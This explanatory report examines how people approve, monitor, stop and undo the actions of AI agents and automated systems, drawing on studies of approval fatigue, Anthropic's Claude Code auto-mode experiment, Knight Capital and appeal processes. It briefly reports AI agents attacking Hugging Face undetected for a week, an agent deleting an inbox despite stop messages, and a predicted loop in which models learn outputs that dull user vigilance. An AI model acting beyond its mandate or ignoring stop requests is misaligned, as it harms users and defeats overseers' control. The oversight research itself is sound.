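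In practice, approval requires information, time, competence, the power to refuse and a reason to use it. The EDPS describes several cases in which some of these were missing. Doctors who used IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, were supposed to catch its mistakes, but many lacked the time and understanding to challenge it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, staff could in theory stop a notice, but their targets rewarded them for issuing more.

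An approver who works for the deployer may also put the deployer's interests first. Researchers at the European Commission ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on decisions about hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. So an approval step inside a delivery platform may protect the platform better than it protects the couriers.

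### Why people approve what they should refuse

An approver who has everything she needs may still accept a bad suggestion. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

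Sterz and colleagues note that it can be rational to stop watching a system that is nearly always right and attend to something else. When nothing bad happens for a while, people learn to be careless. Such carelessness also makes a high rate of agreement with the system hard to interpret. An audit of VioGén, an algorithm that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to it, or it may usually have been right. Telling these explanations apart requires cases where the correct answer is known.

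Anchoring happens when the first thing a person sees pulls her judgment towards it. A judge who learns that software rates a defendant as high-risk will tend to notice the facts that fit the rating, and may end up too close to that rating even after reading the whole file. One remedy is to hide the rating until she has recorded her own view. Explanations are a less reliable remedy, because they can become anchors themselves. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easily understood explanation.

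Approval fatigue comes from repetition. A coding agent, which writes and runs software on its user's computer, may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people tend to overstate their care. One practitioner complained in an interview that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

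In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. This is sensible if dangerous actions look dangerous, but many don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a file called setup.py seems routine, yet approving it permits whatever code the file contains. The study examined 290 incident reports and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do (some reports involved both).

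### Whether the person improves the result

Governments have often assumed that people can oversee algorithms' decisions effectively. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, that required or recommended that a person oversee an algorithm's individual decisions. The policies rarely cited evidence that such oversight works, and Green found that most research suggested it does not. He also argued that promising human oversight does harm, because it makes faulty algorithms easier to adopt and lets agencies and vendors shift accountability onto junior staff. He proposed that agencies should have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval before using it. Legislators have continued to rely on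 human oversight, for instance in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

Green wrote before today's language models, and mainly about tools that give officials a score or a prediction. The meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is also about older systems. It used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can combine experiments that measured different things. People working with AI scored 0.64 above people working alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the combination gained 0.46 where the person was better than the AI, and lost 0.54 where the AI was better.

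In October 2026 the same researchers published an update that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI scored 0.53 above people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI on its own, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so there may be errors. The experiments also varied greatly. Still, they found the same pattern as in 2024 in an almost entirely new set of studies.

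These experiments are imperfect evidence about approval, because in many of them the person and the AI produced something together, whereas an approver may only be able to say yes or no. But they suggest that an approver will help most with tasks she can do better than the tool, and there are fewer of these as tools improve. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. It would make sense to ask an approver about matters on which she has information that the tool lacks.

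### A dangerous command among routine ones

The most direct test of approval for AI agents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. In August 2026 the company made an automated check the default way of approving actions in its coding agent, Claude Code, for most subscribers. The check is separate software that allows actions that seem safe and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in support of the change.

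The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

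Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from the reported ones.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is little more than half a percentage point above the check alone. The testers added little because they refused only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with about 15% of those that it blocked. A second reviewer is most useful when she notices different things from the first.

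The 13.6% figure is a poor measure of how careful people are in general. Anthropic published it while making the check its default, so it had a reason to welcome a low number. The testers were paid to work in a disposable environment, not on their own projects, so they had little reason to study commands that couldn't hurt them. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

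Fatigue is a likely reason the testers did worse later in the session. Or the later figure may include more people who click quickly, since they are more likely to reach their fiftieth request. Having nothing to lose does not explain the decline, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's single permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan gives them more to judge, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things users approve. The most common kind of request, a raw one-line command, is among the least informative. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another way to solve the problem, and refusing 3% of single requests would be about right if 97% were harmless. The gap is good evidence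 that people pay attention to plans, but much weaker evidence that they catch more dangers in them.

#### Approval in plain language

Approvers did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped.

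The assistant described each action in plain language. The whole study took about 11 minutes and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants had reason to stay alert. The unwanted actions were also milder than a dangerous command. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results differed, but Yan's suggests that when people understand what they are approving, approval can work far better than it did for Anthropic's testers.

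Yan asked another 35 participants to set standing rules first, much as the travel manager did in her mandate. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision. When the assistant asked them about unwanted actions, they approved 67%, compared with 40% among people who had to approve or reject every action. They faced fewer requests, so fatigue can't explain the difference.

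Some of the strictest participants had chosen "never" and so dropped out of that comparison, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. Of the 31 who had to decide about the lounge pass, 19 bought it. Even if the other four in the group are counted as refusing, 54% bought it, compared with 32% of those who had set no rules. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already taken precautions. The experiment can't confirm this, and Yan assigned the last recruits to this group without randomising. A mandate with an "ask me" rule provides little protection if the person then approves most of what the agent proposes.

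### When asking is worth the cost

Approval is worth requiring when

*error rate × detection rate × preventable loss > cost of checking and delay.*

The error rate is the share of actions that should not go ahead. The detection rate is the share of those actions that the approver would refuse. The preventable loss is the average loss that a refusal prevents.

Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, that each dangerous command would do $10,000 of damage, and that reading a request costs 50 cents of a programmer's time. If she catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, approval prevents an average of $1.36 in damage per request, so it is worth the cost. If she catches 5%, it prevents 50 cents in damage and breaks even. If an automated check is already running and she catches only 6 more dangerous commands in every 1,053, as Anthropic's testers did, approval prevents less than 6 cents in damage.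 It would then be worth the cost only if each dangerous command did about $88,000 or more of damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on.

A full calculation would also count the good actions that an approver wrongly refuses. The detection rate also depends on how often the agent asks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models attention as a limited budget and finds that asking a person more often can make an agent less safe. This result comes from a model, not an experiment with people, but simple arithmetic shows how it can happen. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session, and software can pick out ten that include 90% of the dangerous ones. If a person reviews all 100, catching 17% of the dangerous ones in the first half and 5% in the second, she catches 11% overall. If she reviews only the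 ten, at 17%, she catches about 15%.

The condition also depends on whom the agent asks. If the travel manager knows nothing about her colleague's passport, her detection rate for visa problems is zero, so asking her is pointless no matter how expensive the ticket is.

Whether approval seems worthwhile also depends on whose losses are counted. When a platform wrongly suspends a courier, the platform loses very little, but the courier loses a week's earnings. If the platform leaves out those earnings, it will skip approval in some cases where it would have been worthwhile. Approval prevents less loss when someone can interrupt the agent in time or easily undo what it did, so it is most useful for actions that are quick to execute and hard to reverse.

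### Who answers when software gives the approval

A user who lets software approve an agent's actions has delegated both the task and the decision about whether each step may go ahead. By the usual test of control and knowledge, she is not responsible for failing to refuse a particular command, because she never saw it.

She still has to answer for the arrangement, as the research leader did for her mail agent. If the agent deletes a database of customers' orders, the customers can ask why it had access to the database and why she didn't require her own approval for deletions. If the check catches more than she would, relying on it was the more careful choice for routine commands, but that doesn't explain why she left the agent free to delete customers' records.

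When software approves actions by default, a user who never changed the setting may not realise that it is doing so on her behalf. Anthropic chose the default and built the check, so it is responsible for both. The user is still responsible for what she could be expected to know, such as which files she gave the agent.

A person who approves an action can be held responsible for more than she controlled. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Compared with people who had a meaningful choice, those who had none felt that they knew less and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. These feelings do not settle who is responsible, but they fit the usual conditions for responsibility, which are knowledge and causal influence. Approving a command that nobody could have understood in the time available is hardly a judgment,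 but the log will record it as one, which makes it easy to blame the person who approved it.

### Losing the skill to judge

An approver may become less competent over time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is often the hardest part. The more the system does, the less the operator practises, and the less prepared she is when she has to step in. She must also monitor a system that her employer installed because it does the job better than she can. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" in a passage that the EDPS quotes.

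Recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. After four centres in Poland introduced AI software that points out possible growths, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 experienced doctors involved found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and exposure to AI was still associated with fewer detections after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

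This was an observational study, so the fall may have other causes, such as a difference in patients or season between the two periods, or a wider trend. The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in this way. The study also concerns doctors doing a task themselves rather than approving a machine's work, but a doctor who has become worse at spotting growths will also be worse at noticing when the software has missed one.

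Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that overseeing them erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Users get less practice at looking for evidence and doubting what they read, and someone who learns a job with an agent's help may never acquire the skill to check its work. They also fear a feedback loop in which tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, developers treat those approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, and that model learns to produce more such summaries.

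The loop is plausible but still a prediction. The case for a gradual loss of skill is also weaker than the case for fatigue. It includes studies like the one in Poland, but some of it rests on users' own reports and early findings about brain activity. A company can test whether its approvers get worse over an afternoon, but it may take years to find out whether they are losing the skills the job requires.

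### Keeping approvers able to judge

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy:

- **Strategic friction** makes people think before they approve, for instance by asking them to record their own view first.
- **Decision design** reduces the number of approvals, by grouping related changes or letting software check whatever needs no judgment.
- **Behavioural monitoring** looks for signs of inattention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
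- **Training and exercises** include regularly doing the work without AI.
- **Workload and scheduling** covers breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- **Role design** ensures that approvers are competent, do not benefit from approving, and have no output targets that penalise refusal.

Steps that deliberately slow approval, such as having reviewers first write down their own view, suit some decisions much better than others. A programmer who had to do this before each of 200 commands would gain little by having an AI tool run them. The step is worthwhile before a company dismisses a worker, because it would take a manager only a few minutes and someone may lose a job.

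Planted errors are an especially informative monitoring method because they directly measure how often reviewers catch errors. The EDPS describes software that airports already use to add fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tell screeners whether they caught them. A company could do the same with dangerous commands, provided it made sure none of them ran, and use the results to decide whether requiring approval is worthwhile. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to evaluate staff.

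The EDPS also recommends having a second person review critical decisions. Seeing the first person's answer may influence the second, so it is safer for them to decide separately. This doubles the work, and it is not enough if each person notices very little. If two of Anthropic's testers had reviewed each command independently, with each catching 13.6%, together they would have caught only about 25%.

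Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. People often adapt by reviewing less. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission requests or told the tool not to ask again about a type of command.

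Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who say that better tools and more transparency will be enough, but argue that explanations help only people who still have the attention and skill to assess them. The *AutoAnalysis* results are more favourable to explanations, since people gained more from AI when it explained itself. But that correlation is based on performance across whole tasks, and an approver matters most in the unusual case where the AI is wrong.

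The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems, making them reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this, and that training on users' preferences may reward outputs that make users less vigilant. Anthropic's experiment supports a narrower version of the objection, because software was already far better than the testers at recognising a clearly dangerous command. Suspending a courier is a different kind of decision because it may depend on something the software has no record of, such as a street the police had closed that evening. It is still worth asking a dispatcher who knows about the closure.

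## Stopping and undoing actions that outrun people

If the platform suspends the courier without asking the dispatcher, her knowledge of the street closure can help only through an override. To override the suspension, someone has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene, stop the tool, and undo what it has already done.

People can get stuck at any of these steps. When OpenClaw was deleting Summer Yue's inbox, she noticed and knew what she wanted, but her messages didn't stop it. The dispatcher may be able to restore the courier's account with one click but never notice that it is blocked. A better stop button would have helped Yue, but it wouldn't help the dispatcher notice the blocked account.

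### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its order router. The router, which split up customers' orders and sent them to the market, was far simpler software than an AI agent. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

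A technician had copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting meant for the new feature switched it on. The old code no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, it sent millions of orders while processing 212 customer orders, resulting in over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

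Knight could have noticed the problem before trading began. From 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly understand it, because the account mixed positions from several sources and the monitoring screen lagged under the volume.

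Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians searched for the cause while the orders continued. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers fail in the same way. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*.

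The SEC put most weight on the lack of automatic controls. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. It had no automatic limit for the whole firm, and it did not require a second technician to check new code. The SEC thought a simple double-check could have averted the event.

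### The harm that comes before the stop

The harm that remains after an override is roughly

*actions per minute × minutes until the stop takes effect × harm per action − what people can undo.*

A person needs time to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and stop the tool. No override can prevent the harm done in the shortest time anyone could realistically take to do this.

The table below applies the formula to Knight and to a much slower system, an office vending machine run by Anthropic's model Claude. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that the machine, which Anthropic had Claude run in 2025, lost money over a month partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost. The vending figures in the table are invented, and Knight's are averages calculated from the SEC's numbers.

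| | Vending machine | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 0.0028 (four sales a day) | 89,000 |
| Minutes until the stop takes effect | 43,200 (30 days) | 45 |
| Harm per action | $5 | $115 |
| Undone afterwards | Nothing | Already deducted |
| Harm that remains | $600 | $460 million |
| Harm if someone had stopped it in five minutes | 7 cents on average | $51 million |

The owner of the vending machine does not need to react quickly, because she could cut the loss to $140 by checking the accounts every week instead of every month. At Knight, even a person who did very well and completed all four steps within five minutes would have left a loss of about $51 million. To keep the loss below $1 million, the stop would have had to take effect within six seconds.

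The formula assumes that every action does the same harm, which is seldom true. Knight's loss depended on how prices moved and on how it got rid of the shares. A mail agent may do all its damage with the first message, so stopping later ones would not reduce the harm. Knight's loss also excludes the effects on other traders. Its orders moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some traders paid more than they otherwise would have, while others got better prices.

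### What markets use in place of human reaction

Markets have safeguards that work on each part of the formula without waiting for a person to react. Limits on orders reduce the number and size of harmful actions, automatic halts shorten the time before trading stops, and cancellation rules increase how much people can undo.

The limits come from the SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010. It requires brokers to have controls designed to block an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has a price or size that is out of range, or seems to duplicate another order. Knight checked orders at earlier stages but not at the last point before sending them to the market, where the fault was.

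Exchanges introduced automatic halts for individual stocks after 6 May 2010, when many US share prices quickly collapsed and recovered. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said these circuit breakers had helped limit the damage from Knight's failure, according to the law firm CMS's *SEC* (2012). But a halt triggered by price changes won't stop even a large number of orders if prices hardly move. Some trades also go through after a price has triggered a halt but before trading stops. A notice from the SEC (2011) describes a New York Stock Exchange rule for cancelling these "latency trades" if they went past the trigger price by a set percentage (3%, 5% or 10%).

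Exchanges can cancel trades as a last resort. Nasdaq's rule on clearly erroneous trades covers prices "substantially inconsistent with the market price at the time of execution", as quoted by Treasury & Risk (2012). After the crash of May 2010, exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from earlier levels, according to the SEC (2010). One stock affected by Knight's failure, Wizzard Software, rose from $3.50 to $14.76, which is the kind of price such rules are for. The rules are narrow because the trader on the other side may have relied on the sale. That narrowness is also why Knight had to keep most of the 4 million unwanted trades it made.

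### What carries over to AI agents

Limits applied before an action work well for AI agents too. A deployer can cap how many messages an agent sends in an hour and compare the number of items it receives with the number it sends. If a mail agent receives 40 items and tries to send 4,000 messages, software can pause it without analyzing their content. This is much cruder than checking each action against the agent's mandate, but it can catch faults that nobody anticipated. It misses a single message sent to the wrong person, because the volume is normal.

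Automatic halts need a signal to trigger them, and few agents produce one as clear as a share price. Halts must also take effect before the harm is done. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) describes agents that observe, reason and act at the same time, and warns that one may take a harmful action before slower monitoring can intervene. Requiring each risky action to pass a check before it runs is therefore safer than monitoring the agent in parallel.

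Of the safeguards exchanges use, cancellation is the hardest to apply to AI tools. An exchange can cancel a trade because both sides trade under its rules, it keeps the record, and it can use the market price to identify errors. Nobody is in that position with an email or a published file. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone has saved that state, the person undoing the action has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email fails the third condition as soon as the recipient reads it, even if the sender can delete it.

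Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use on a five-level scale of reversibility. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they gave 115 a draft label of irreversible. When one of the two researchers reviewed the draft labels for 148 tools with an AI system's help, he agreed with only about half, and nearly all his changes rated the tool as harder to undo.

### From approving to watching

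Most agents are much slower than Knight's router, so a person might still have time to watch one and step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how people supervise Claude Code. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

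Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. It concludes that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. A change of strategy is a plausible explanation, because someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, and approval fatigue gives her a reason to stop approving each one. If people had just stopped paying attention as they gained experience, interruptions should have become rarer.

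But the two rates are separate averages for users with similar experience, so they don't show that the same people do both. Some experienced users may approve everything and walk away, while others watch closely and interrupt often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that more than 90% of experienced users' turns run without interruption, but it's impossible to tell from the figures how many of those turns anyone watched.

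These figures also don't show whether people interrupt in time or for safety reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect Claude Code's settings at the time, which made it ask about every action unless the user changed them. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

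The study is also mostly about software development, where people can test work before releasing it and usually reverse it afterward. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents of many kinds, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. This is compatible with Waghmare and Sufi, who counted the tools agents could use rather than how often agents used them. But 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions, and watching an agent is of little use for those unless the person intervenes before they happen.

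Agents become harder to supervise as they work for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Later data in *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch) suggest that more than 80% of long-running turns involve little supervision.

### A week to notice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face says the attack began on 9 July (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI identified its own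 agents as the attackers.

OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it ended, so a faster stop button would not have helped OpenAI limit it. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI later said that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Knight's 97 emails were similar signals. A deployer that relies on overrides therefore has to decide beforehand which signals should stop a tool automatically and who must respond to the rest.

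### Designs that put time back

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends concentrating human decisions at defined points, according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) explain in *Revisable by Design* that once an agent has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with what the user now wants, such as sending an email, no algorithm can fully satisfy her. They suggest changing the tools and the order of work, for instance by leaving irreversible steps until last. An agent booking a trip could compare flights, check visas and choose hotels before it buys anything.

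**Delayed execution** holds every action for a fixed time before it takes effect. Suppose a faulty agent sends one wrong message a minute and its user stops it after 15 minutes. A ten-minute delay reduces the number of wrong messages that go out from 15 to five, provided that stopping the agent also cancels the messages still waiting. If the delay is longer than the time it takes to stop the agent, none go out. However, the delay also makes every good message late, and it helps only if a person or some software is checking in the meantime.

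**Staging** means the agent works on a copy, or prepares drafts, and a person releases the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version called a dry run, in which the agent simulates a plan and shows the predicted changes before making any. The person can then judge the work as a whole, including patterns she couldn't see in single actions. But she may only skim such a large batch, and the real files or prices may have changed by the time she releases it.

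**Holding only the risky branch** lets the agent continue the rest of the task. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which software saves the risky action exactly as the agent proposed it and asks someone for approval. If the person approves, the software runs the saved version, so the agent cannot substitute something else. For the trip to Lisbon, the agent could book hotels while a non-refundable ticket awaits approval. However, the fare may rise before anyone answers, and the hotel bookings may be useless if the answer is no.

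Holding actions works only if the right ones are held. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, says its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. The agent then often finds a safer way to continue, so users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. These are the vendor's own figures, and they measure convenience, not how many harmful actions get through.

Waghmare and Sufi offer some evidence on the trade-off. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see which actions different rules would have held. In 29 runs they could tie a successful attack to a particular action.

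| Rule | Pauses per harmless run | Attack actions held |
|---|---|---|
| Hold only high-severity actions | 0.9 | 9 of 29 |
| Hold every action that changes something | 1.6 | 18 of 29 |
| Also hold actions that could send out data the agent has read | 1.6 | 29 of 29 |

The last rule seems to add almost no burden, but all 11 of the additional catches depend on treating a web page visit as a way of leaking data. The replay also can't show whether a person would have refused the actions at each pause.

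An agent with **reversible defaults** acts at once but chooses an option that someone can undo, such as archiving an email instead of deleting it or buying a refundable ticket. The drawbacks are higher fares, more storage, and the retention of data that someone may have wanted deleted. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls rollback, or undoing what an agent has done, the most demanding kind of intervention to support, because the system must save earlier states and have a compensating action for each effect outside it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and undoing outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

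Undoing an agent's action can cause further damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's mistake and the other person's work. Merging the versions kept the later work, but if both edits were to the same line, the procedure had to leave the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Users may also take more risks if they believe they can reverse everything. *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore proposes that the undo screen clearly mark the steps that can't be reversed.

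### When waiting does harm

As with approval, a delay is worth having when it prevents more harm than it causes. If one email in 1,000 is wrong, each wrong one does $500 of damage, and a ten-minute delay lets the user catch half of them, the delay saves an average of 25 cents per email. Most email can arrive ten minutes late without harm, so the delay is worthwhile. The same delay could be dangerous for an agent that responds to fire emergencies, one of the uses Anthropic found. A false alarm wastes a fire crew's time, but holding back a real one for ten minutes could kill somebody, so the agent should raise the alarm at once and let a person call it off.

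Stopping a tool can also do harm. An agent halted halfway through moving a company's files may leave some in the old place and some in the new, and Knight's attempted repair made its failure worse. Whoever sets up the tool should decide in advance where it can safely stop. Going back to the beginning is safe but wasteful. In simulated tasks, Zhai and colleagues had an agent go back only to the first step that conflicted with the user's new instruction. This worked about as well as starting over, and the agent discarded about a fifteenth as many steps.

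The courier is harmed by the platform's delay in correcting the mistake. Holding every suspension until a dispatcher has reviewed it would protect honest couriers, but it would let a thief keep taking meals over the weekend. The platform could instead block the account immediately and keep paying the courier's average earnings until the dispatcher decides. It would pay some thieves for a few days, but a wrongly suspended courier would no longer lose a week's income. The payments would also give the platform a reason to decide quickly. The dispatcher still has to find out that the suspension may be a mistake, and the courier is the person most likely to know that.

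## Notice, reasons and appeal for the people affected

The courier knows that police had closed the street, but the dispatcher will hear this only if the courier finds out about the suspension, learns the reason for it and manages to reach her. An appeal is the only safeguard that starts with the affected person, so it is good at catching mistakes that nobody at the platform could see. Anything that makes appealing harder leaves some of those mistakes uncorrected.

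### Five steps to getting an account back

The courier first has to learn that there was a decision, and whether a person or software made it. An app that offers no work looks much the same after a suspension as on a slow evening. A courier who assumes a manager looked into the complaint may think arguing is pointless, but can reasonably ask for a person to look at the case for the first time after learning that a score crossed a threshold. So it mattered that Uber had not adequately told its drivers that software was deactivating them.

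The courier then needs reasons specific enough to answer. A courier who is told only of "suspected fraud" can only deny it, but one who is told that a customer reported a missing meal at 7:40 on Friday can explain about the police. The reasons also have to arrive in time. The insurer UnitedHealth tells patients in nursing facilities when their coverage is ending, but gives them a detailed explanation only if they appeal, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). This saves work because most people never appeal, but patients have to decide whether to appeal before they can see how strong the case against them is.

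To support the explanation, the courier needs the phone's location history, which might show a long wait at the police barrier. The platform holds that data. The courier doesn't need everything the platform has, and a full log could expose customers' private data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests that an affected outsider may need only four things: the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a route to correction. That would be enough to start an appeal, but the courier would also need the location data to win it.

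An appeal has to reach someone who can change the result. A help-desk worker who can read the fraud score but not overrule it can't help the courier, and neither can software that recalculates the same score from the same data. Even someone with that power may be reluctant to contradict their employer. Medicare Advantage insurers, which run private plans that provide public health insurance mainly to older Americans, must send a case to an independent reviewer when they reject an appeal. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the health department's inspector general has suggested that this requirement makes insurers examine appeals more carefully themselves.

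Finally, the platform has to restore what the courier lost, including the week's earnings. If the complaint about the missing meal stays in the courier's file, the next one may push the score over the threshold again, and the courier will have to repeat the process.

Failures at these steps compound. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends 100 couriers, and 80% of those who reach each step get past it. Only 33 will complete all five. Perfecting any one step would raise the number to 41. But if one step works for only 10%, the number falls to four, and even perfecting all the other steps would raise it only to ten. So a platform that hides its appeal form would help more couriers by making the form easy to find than by hiring excellent reviewers.

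### Who bears the loss in the meantime

If a courier's suspension takes effect at once, the courier bears the risk of a mistake until the appeal ends. Continuing to pay the courier until a person has decided shifts that risk to the platform.

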